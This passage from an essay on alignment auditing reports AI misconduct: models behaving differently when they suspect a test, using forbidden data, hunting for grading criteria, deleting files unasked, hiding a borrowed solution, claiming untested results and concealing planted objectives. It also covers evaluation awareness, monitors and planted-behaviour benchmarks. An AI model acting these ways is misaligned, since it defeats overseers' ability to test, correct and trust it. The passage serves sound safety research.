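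Dull latents are a general problem in this work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls many latents "boring" because they track syntax or particular words, and proposes averaging the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a small model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the SAE trained on averaged activations was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new latents as a description of a message 77 per cent of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular message in a group of ten, with a success rate of 74 per cent compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary latents.

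The comparison sets make the Sonnet 4.5 finding more convincing. None of the four latents ranked in the top ten on ordinary chat questions, where most of the growth was in latents for the format of a conversation. The researchers measured the latents on the prompts alone for the honeypots, so the model's own remarks about being in a test cannot explain the growth there. They included the model's answers in the other three misalignment tests, where such remarks might explain it.

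### Whether the latents affected behaviour

To find out whether these latents mattered, Anthropic steered the model away from each of them, and from each of ten other directions it suspected were involved in evaluation awareness. Six of the ten were SAE latents found less systematically, for example by looking at which latents were active when the model mentioned a test. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

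On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model took no misaligned actions and mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, usually on 1 to 5 per cent of prompts and at most on 8 to 9 per cent. Suppressing ten random latents led to no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply due to disturbing the model.

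However, the 8 to 9 per cent figure is the highest of 14 results, and only four of the 14 directions came from the open search. The researchers also tuned the steering strength for the largest effect that didn't garble the answers. They matched the random latents in strength to the other SAE latents but not to the four directions from contrasting prompts, so the comparison is weaker for those four.

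The evidence is better for the "fake or suspicious content" latent. The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 longer scenarios run by an AI auditor, and suppressing this latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", but with the latent suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

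The effect depended heavily on the test. Suppressing the directions produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 research sabotage prompts and none on the financial crimes test. Even in the worst honeypot result, the model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 per cent of prompts. Without steering, the four latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of an earlier snapshot's answers would be misaligned.

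### The missing deception latent

None of the latents that had changed most were related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic counted this as evidence that the model was not trying to fool its evaluators, but described the experiments as "far from airtight".

That caution is justified, because the method could miss such a latent in several ways. One of the four latents in the table is numbered 1016802, so the SAE presumably had over a million, but the published lists stop at ten. Averaging over tokens also hides brief activity. If a latent had a strength of 10 on five tokens of a 5,000-token transcript and zero on the rest, its average would be 0.01. A latent that was equally active in both snapshots would show no growth.

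The growth in a latent's activity may also be a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use, describes an attempt to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had increased during post-training. The researchers struggled to find a clear correlation between how much a latent's activity had shifted and how much steering with it changed behaviour. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more. If other models also lack a clear correlation, ranking latents by growth will put many unimportant ones at the top and leave some important ones far down.

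### How unanticipated the find was

Anthropic already knew that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests before an SAE showed it, so the find was like an object already in an astronomer's catalogue. The model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested, and Anthropic had seen these become more common during training. That increase and the diffing result were the company's two reasons for making evaluation awareness the focus of the audit.

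The search still added the finding that the representation had grown even on prompts, before the model had written anything. The result was also unanticipated in Peng and colleagues' weaker sense, since few people would have guessed that a latent for placeholder text would grow most on a blackmail test.

Another method in the same audit turned up something harder to foresee. Logit diff amplification works on logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference between a model and an earlier one:

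amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged, and setting it to 1 doubles any change in the scores between the two models. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention being tested more often and also made it blunt. It sometimes offered users who had their facts wrong "a reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably came from training the model to flatter people less, and warns that too much of this training could make a model rude. The method needs no dictionary or labels, but it can only reveal changes that affect what the model writes.

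### Turning activations into text

An SAE describes every activation with the same fixed list of latents, which someone then has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the latents with ordinary prose.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average of

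loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to get h back from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which training makes a description more likely if it led to a good copy.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To reduce this risk, the researchers first trained both networks on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the copies improved. To check for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The copies got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in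 the plain meaning of the descriptions.

After the first training step, the copies captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the full training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. The remaining variance may include things the descriptions leave out. The initial summaries may also bias the results, because the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text.

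### Why a model answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe the activations from one such conversation. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian.

"Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This suggests that the mention of vodka didn't give the model the idea. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

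This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated some foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The odd behaviour was already known, but the NLA's output pointed to a cause that nobody had proposed. The researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question if they had used a method that requires one.

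The NLA also helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the result of a calculation. The researchers had rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this by tracing which SAE latents had contributed to the final answer.

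Researchers can also steer a model by editing the descriptions. In one experiment, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of a token in the system prompt, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The model's behaviour in this experiment was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

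### False details in the descriptions

Some NLA descriptions also include made-up details. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the rhyme. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the claims in such descriptions against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstructed activation more than removing a false one did. But the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

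These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can read. When a description attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model, researchers have nothing comparable to check it against. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred.

The compute NLAs require is another obstacle to using them for a wide search. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, and the researchers found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also tested NLAs on a model with a planted motive, which gives a better idea of how often the method succeeds.

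### Unspoken awareness of tests

The researchers then used NLAs to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript of the model's answers and had another model check the NLA descriptions at those tokens for signs of evaluation awareness. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed such signs.

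Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the main results. In 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether the model would do damage while coding, the method flagged signs that the model suspected a test, although the model never mentioned one. It flagged the same signs in 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on claude.ai.

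It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, both about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4 per cent as a rough noise level. In ten of the 16 tests they tried, it flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of these the model never mentioned being tested.

The percentages depend on the rule for flagging. If the checker wrongly marked one description in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would have at least one false positive among their 50 tokens. The rule can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate of open statements, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the part of a long answer where the model mentioned the test. The researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons. In the 11 tests they tried, rewriting prompts to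 look more realistic usually lowered the rate and never raised it.

An earlier NLA gave similar results on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits, most of it unspoken, and in 7 of about 2,700 turns of real coding work. A probe for the same concept correlated only weakly with the NLA's results, so at least one of the two is a poor measure.

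All these rates come from a targeted search. The NLA could generate any description, but the researchers counted only those that mentioned one named concept.

### Misaligned personas

Open search has also helped to explain emergent misalignment, a surprising effect of training. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

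In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied the effect in GPT-4o with SAEs. They found a small number of "misaligned persona" latents, which correspond to undesirable character traits such as toxicity and sarcasm. Narrow training on bad examples made these latents more active in general, which led to the wider misbehaviour. The researchers knew what they wanted to explain but did not have to guess the cause in advance. In that respect, the discovery was more open than that of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

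Similar latents exist in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training these models on bad medical advice strengthened latents for cruelty, fictional villains and psychological manipulation, and removing ten such latents from each model made misaligned answers much less common. But finding those ten meant sorting through the 200 latents that had shifted most, out of 131,072, using AI-written labels and steering tests. Many of the misalignment latents also strengthened, though less, when the models were trained on good medical advice, so the bad advice doesn't explain all of the increase.

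### Learning from annoyed users

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that searches ChatGPT conversations rather than the model's internals. The conversations come from users whose settings allow this. A reasoning model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. The method then groups the problems it finds into common themes.

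The user's mood, like clicks in the search of news headlines, directs attention without anyone having to name the fault. Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Mood is therefore a useful clue but a weak filter. If 1 per cent of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2 per cent of those in which the mood got worse would, and the judge would still have to identify them.

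In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Each message looked fine on its own, and the habit was only a borderline violation of the rules, so a list of known risks would probably not have included it.

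The method also rediscovered several known differences between OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5's tone being less friendly than GPT-4o's, although nobody had told the judges to look for them. These rediscoveries are encouraging, but they don't show how many unknown problems the method would find.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on users reacting badly, so it can miss cases where a user believes a false answer or enjoys being flattered. One find was partly luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, which may have been a scam, and the method flagged the conversation because the distress in the message looked like the user's own.

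### Monitoring for concepts on a list

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on a targeted search. The researchers listed concepts including deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend), then identified SAE latents for them. They added other latents that had stood out in earlier investigations, so the search also drew on some results of more open work.

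The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. They discarded groups in which the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a character in a story behaving deceptively, and read the most worrying of the rest.

By design, each latent flags about 1 per cent of transcripts that resemble the reference set, whether or not anything is wrong with them. Anthropic gives examples of useful flags but does not report how many others it discarded, so nobody else can calculate what share of the flags were false.

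In one example, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched through files for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. The latent was on the list, but it helped the researchers find a fault in the training exercise they had not known about.

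The same system card reports an unexpected relationship between familiar concepts. Directions for positive emotions became more active shortly before the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Steering towards these emotions made such actions more likely, and steering towards negative emotions made them less likely. Norris would call this a new phenomenon rather than a new type of object. The search was only partly open because the researchers had chosen which emotions and other directions to test.

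### Searches in later system cards

Anthropic made its searches somewhat more open during 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes a combination of both kinds of search. Probes for listed concerns ran on every transcript during most of post-training. An AI investigator then used an NLA to examine the concerning transcripts, along with examples of misbehaviour from other sources. The investigator was told to look for places where the model's internal representations did not match its stated reasoning, but not which concepts to look for.

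Some of the results were unusual. The model was supposed to search a database exhaustively, but it stopped after one query and reported that there was nothing to find. The NLA's descriptions mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Near the end of a long coding session, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned tiredness, though the model itself never mentioned it.

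False beliefs about a budget and something like fatigue are less obvious things to look for than deception or evaluation awareness, so these two patterns are among the better candidates for an unanticipated find. But the evidence is thin. It consists of NLA descriptions and the probes that flagged the transcripts, and Anthropic reports no steering experiment on either pattern. The verbalizer may have learned that complaints of tiredness often accompany long, difficult sessions, and added tiredness to its descriptions when the activations didn't represent it.

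Even a targeted probe can find something other than its target. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model, working on a coding task, had found the reference solution in the project's history. The model used the solution and didn't mention this in its report to the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes a procedure closer to an astronomer's, in which Claude grouped the investigator's findings into patterns and people reviewed the groups. The card lists ten patterns, including awareness of having made something up and treating an action as approved when the user never approved it. In one example, the model claimed that its new strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in tests, though it had run none. The NLA described that passage as "fabricated-but-plausible".

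Anthropic considered the ten patterns consistent with what it had seen in earlier models. Like the searches of the ZTF, Euclid and Hubble data, this search found new examples but reported no new class. It was unlikely to find one, because the investigator examined only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot. Transcripts containing an unfamiliar representation with no visible effect on behaviour would probably never have reached the investigator.

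### What nobody can count

None of these searches provides an estimate of recall, because nobody has a list of the important representations in a production model.

Martin Harwit's method of checking how often different instruments find the same thing offers little help with this, because the instruments used here are not very different. Diffing, NLAs, probes and the models' own statements all pointed to evaluation awareness, but Anthropic used all four on its own models, largely on the same kinds of misalignment test, and the people who interpreted the results were already interested in evaluation awareness. All four could miss anything that does not appear in those tests or that nobody thinks to follow up.

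Outside researchers cannot easily check these findings because they lack access to the activations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several open models, so others can at least study the method. But to measure what a search misses, researchers need to know what there is to find in a model, and the surest way to know is to hide something in it themselves.

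## Tests with a planted answer

In a planted test, researchers hide something in the material and count how often a search finds it. The ZTF team did this with 15 fake light curves. NASA's Kepler space telescope team did it with 146,295 artificial planets, because it needed to know how many planets its search had missed to work out how common planets are.

### Artificial planets in Kepler's data

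Kepler measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars roughly every half hour over four years. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, which is called a transit. Software looked for dips that repeated at regular intervals. It required at least three dips with a combined strength of at least 7.1, measured relative to the noise in that star's record. A program called the Robovetter then sorted the detections into planet candidates and false positives.

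In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) tested the search software by adding one artificial planet to the data for each star and processing the result as usual. They altered the pixel data before the software measured the star's brightness or removed instrumental drifts, so any step that could damage a real transit could also damage an artificial one. Most of the planets had orbital periods between 0.5 and 500 days. Their signal strengths ranged from 0 to 20, so some were impossible to detect and others were easy.

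The software recovered 45,281 of the planets, or 31 per cent. That figure means little by itself, because the team had deliberately made many signals too weak. What matters is how recovery changes with strength. For stars without much slow variation in brightness, and planets with at least four transits and periods under 350 days, the team fitted the curve

share recovered = 0.973 × G(s)

where s is the expected signal strength and G is a gamma distribution's cumulative curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 (its shape is 33.54 and its scale 0.2478). The curve gives these values:

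| Expected signal strength | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4% |
| 7.1 (the threshold) | 20% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 12 | 96% |
| 15 | 97% |

A planet exactly at the threshold had only a one in five chance of being detected. One reason is that the software tries a fixed grid of periods and transit lengths, and the real values usually fall between the grid points. The software typically measured a signal about 5 per cent weaker than expected.

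Astronomers can use such a curve to correct their counts. If they find 17 planets of a kind that the search recovers 85 per cent of the time, there were probably about 20. The curve must match the planets being counted, because recovery varies with the planet's period and the star's brightness. For strong signals, recovery was 95 to 96 per cent at most periods up to 300 days and 87 to 91 per cent at the longest periods. It was also lower for the faintest stars, at 81 per cent.

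Testing one artificial planet per star shows only how well the software performs on average. In a companion experiment, the Kepler team ran about 600,000 artificial planets through part of the software for each of about 100 stars. That experiment was crucial in identifying the stars whose planets the software is more likely to miss, which are those whose brightness varies slowly. In the main test, the software recovered 97 per cent of strong signals from the steadier stars and 90 per cent from the more variable ones.

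Vetting can reject a planet that the search has detected. Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, found that the Robovetter accepted 85.2 per cent of the artificial planets that the search had recovered. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, it accepted 76.7 per cent. In the mission's early years, people vetted the detections by eye, and they could not feasibly have done the same for tens of thousands of artificial ones. Christiansen and colleagues consider removing people from the process the most important step towards measuring its efficiency. This is a problem for open searches, which usually depend on a person noticing something odd.

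The Kepler team could also test the Robovetter on real planets. It rejected 44 of the 2,279 confirmed planets in the catalogue, or just under 2 per cent, a far lower rate than for artificial planets. Confirmed planets are probably easier cases on average, since astronomers were able to confirm them. Even so, the 44 included Kepler-10b, a well-established rocky planet that orbits its star in 0.84 days. Earlier software had distorted its strong, rapidly repeating signal.

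Thompson and colleagues warn that their measurements apply only to the types of transit they injected. The catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit a pair of stars, because the search looks for regular dips and the timing and shape of these planets' transits vary in complicated ways. Astronomers found several of them in Kepler's data by other means. Nobody could have told from the 97 per cent figure that the search missed these planets.

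### A contest with classes left out

A planted test can come closer to a search for the unforeseen if its designers withhold a class from the people who build the search. The PLAsTiCC contest did this in 2018. Entrants in this public contest on Kaggle, a website for data competitions, classified simulated light curves like those a large new survey telescope would record. In *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, Allam, Bahmanyar and colleagues (2018) asked how well software could classify the curves when the training examples were not representative of the sky.

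In *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, Hložek, Ponder and colleagues (2020) list the four kinds of object that the organisers left out of the training data: pair-instability supernovae, calcium-rich transients and intermediate-luminosity optical transients (both rare kinds of outburst), and microlensing by pairs of stars. Entrants had to give each object a probability of belonging to a class called "Other", about which the organisers told them nothing.

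The best entrants did not try to detect the new objects. The contest's penalty was minus the logarithm of the probability an entrant had given to the correct class, with some classes weighted more heavily. Under this rule, giving every object a 4 per cent chance of being "Other" adds only about 0.04 to the penalty for an ordinary object and limits the penalty for a new one to 3.2 before weighting. *Avocado* (2019) describes a classifier that used this 4 per cent for objects inside our galaxy. Its formulas for "Other" came from submitting guesses during the contest and watching how the score changed. The top five teams all used similar formulas, and *Avocado* reports no known case of anyone identifying the new objects.

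The withheld objects may still have been possible to find. With feedback from a user, Ishida and colleagues' algorithm found many pair-instability supernovae in other simulated light curves. But PLAsTiCC's entrants had no such feedback, and they could improve their scores by hedging. A better measure would have been the number of withheld objects among the few hundred that each entrant ranked as strangest, because giving every object the same probability produces no ranking.

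### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted the answer in a language model. During training, developers often use a reward model, a separate AI that imitates human judgement to score the main model's answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

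The resulting model also exploited the other five. This was the evidence that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models liked, and not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily admitted to this objective, so the researchers also trained it to conceal its reasons.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. A reader's notes on the study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, add that this team could only send the model prompts, and that only two of the other three had SAEs. The fourth team therefore lacked both the model's weights and its training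 data. Because only one team was in that position, the result cannot show how much each mattered.

However, there is good reason to think the data mattered most, because the successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward models, where they could read the list of flaws or ask the model for it. They reached those documents in various ways, including chatting with the model to catalogue its quirks and asking it to rate its own personality (its score for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10). They also wrote the opening of its answers as if it had begun revealing its private reasoning, and it sometimes continued with a statement that it should not discuss reward models.

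In the fastest success, one researcher used an SAE to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a prompt about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active latents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search engine for the training data returned the same documents when given the same prompt. The prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so the SAE might have only matched topics rather than revealed something hidden in the model.

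The SAE had some advantage in a harder case. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette returns recipes. But when the model wrote such a recipe, latents about flaws in reward models were active alongside those about cooking. Switching the reward-model latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is evidence of a link between the chocolate and reward-model flaws, which a search by topic would have missed.

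Human teams can play such a game only once, since they know the answer afterwards, but AI agents can repeat it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same model to an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of runs under conditions the researchers consider realistic, and it tended to fixate on early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

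In a test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless models included as controls. The three models had no training in concealment, which made the test easier. The sample was also very small. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and no false alarms out of two with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent.

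### AuditBench

A test on one planted model can show little about which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 planted models by giving each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

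The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, with one of two methods. The milder method used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised examples of confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

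The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It had to submit ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
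| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means that another AI writes and runs many varied prompts. Without that help, these tools gave no improvement over ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

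White-box tools, which use the model's activations, did less well. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. In the group where the five white-box tools helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

The way the model was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had milder concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger concealment training. In this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

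This also explains much of the success of text completion. The scaffolded version succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, even against the stronger concealment training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour can easily produce another when asked to continue a text. If an unwanted behaviour arose in ordinary training, the model would have no such documents to imitate.

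The poor result for SAEs calls for similar caution. The researchers used a dictionary that Goodfire had trained before anyone planted the behaviours. Jiang and colleagues suspected that Goodfire had removed many harmful latents from its public list. The tool also discarded tokens whose active latents had no common theme, which reduces noise but could hide an unfamiliar combination.

SAEs did help with one of the models that had learned to express doubt about laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about AI governance led it to ask the right questions. But this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, also did better on it, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs.

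In other cases a tool found the evidence but the agent didn't use it. One model wrote programs that faked success by hard-coding the expected test results. Its SAE latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Petri's results made agents much better at finding models that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but much worse at finding ones with strong views on animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). The agents relied on what Petri had already looked for and questioned the model only a third as often.

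### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

To test NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the reward-model objective. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the earlier study. To succeed, its report had to do more than list the model's odd behaviours; it had to establish that the model knew they exploited documented flaws in reward models.

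The researchers trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that included none of the invented documents. According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that connected the behaviours.

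An NLA still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all of the training data. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all of the data. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

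An NLA is clearly useful on this test, but an agent with one and no training data still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, even though the model was acting on its hidden objective in dozens of ways. NLAs mainly helped to explain behaviours that were already visible, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

The test also gave the NLA help that a real audit would lack. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a latent for reward-model flaws there. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular quirks but never reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the better layer. The NLA also began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents. Its output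 may have come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. That could be just as useful to an auditor, but the result is weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

### Known answers that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing for things that a model has learned by itself and that they can check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it blog posts by people of known age, extracts from books of known date, and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They then asked it to identify the age group, period or native language, wording the question in 32 ways.

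The model was usually poor at this when it read the text. The researchers then gave it NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from the text, and it did better with almost every wording. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly, and no one had put it there for the test. But the researchers chose the three properties and asked about them by name, so the results show that the descriptions contained the information, but not that an auditor would have noticed it.

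The known answer also let them check the NLA's training. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, but the score for a book's period and one for unspoken mathematical reasoning fell, even though the NLA kept getting better at reconstructing activations. A developer who judged the NLA only by its reconstructions would have trained it past its best point for some kinds of audit.

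Other tests showed how the number of tokens a representation spans affects the search. To save computing time, a researcher can average the activations from many tokens and describe the average once. For models trained to keep a secret word, recovery of the word fell steadily as the average covered more tokens, because the word appeared mainly at one point in the conversation. When a model had invented a fact, averaging helped until it covered more tokens than the invented passage. These tests are the closest that work on language models comes to Kepler's recovery curve, though they relate recovery to the length of a signal instead of its strength.

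### How far the results carry over

An open search looks for something unforeseen that arose by itself, and planted behaviours are probably easier to find. Researchers train planted behaviours into a model over a short period, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training alters a small and easily read part of the model's representations. A behaviour that developed gradually, from many parts of the training data, may leave more scattered traces.

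The searchers also know roughly what they are looking for. The human teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and each received an example. AuditBench's agents knew there was a planted behaviour to identify. An auditor of a production model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or what kind of thing it might be. AuditBench can also count a discovery against the agent, because Llama has quirks of its own. An agent that submits ten real but unplanted problems scores zero.

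Planted tests may not always overstate recall. Most models with natural faults were not trained to hide them (the model that answered in Russian did so openly), and AuditBench's results show how much such training can matter.

The best defence of planted tests is that artificial planets were useful for testing Kepler's search. They gave a reliable measure of how well it finds planets that cause regular dips in starlight, and astronomers who study other kinds of planets know they need another test. Similarly, AuditBench measures how well certain agents find narrow, recently trained behaviours, which is worth knowing. A method that fails to find these is unlikely to do well on something subtler.

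This defence is only partly convincing. The Kepler team knew what a transit looks like, because a planet of a given size blocks a known share of its star's light. It could also compare its results with more than 2,000 confirmed planets. Nobody knows how closely a behaviour planted in an AI model resembles one that arises naturally, and there are few confirmed natural cases to compare it with.

Researchers could add to those cases. Anthropic now understands why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, so it could give that version to auditors who have not heard the explanation and see how many find the faulty training data. Researchers could also plant the same behaviour with 30, 300 and 3,000 examples and plot how the recovery rate changes with the number of examples, as Kepler's team did with signal strength. They could also follow PLAsTiCC by developing a search method on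 some kinds of behaviour and testing it on kinds its developers have never seen, which would be closer to a search for something unforeseen.

Even a perfect measure of recall would not account for false finds. An AuditBench run counts as a success if at least one of its ten guesses is right, no matter how many of the others are wrong.

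## Tests where nothing should be found

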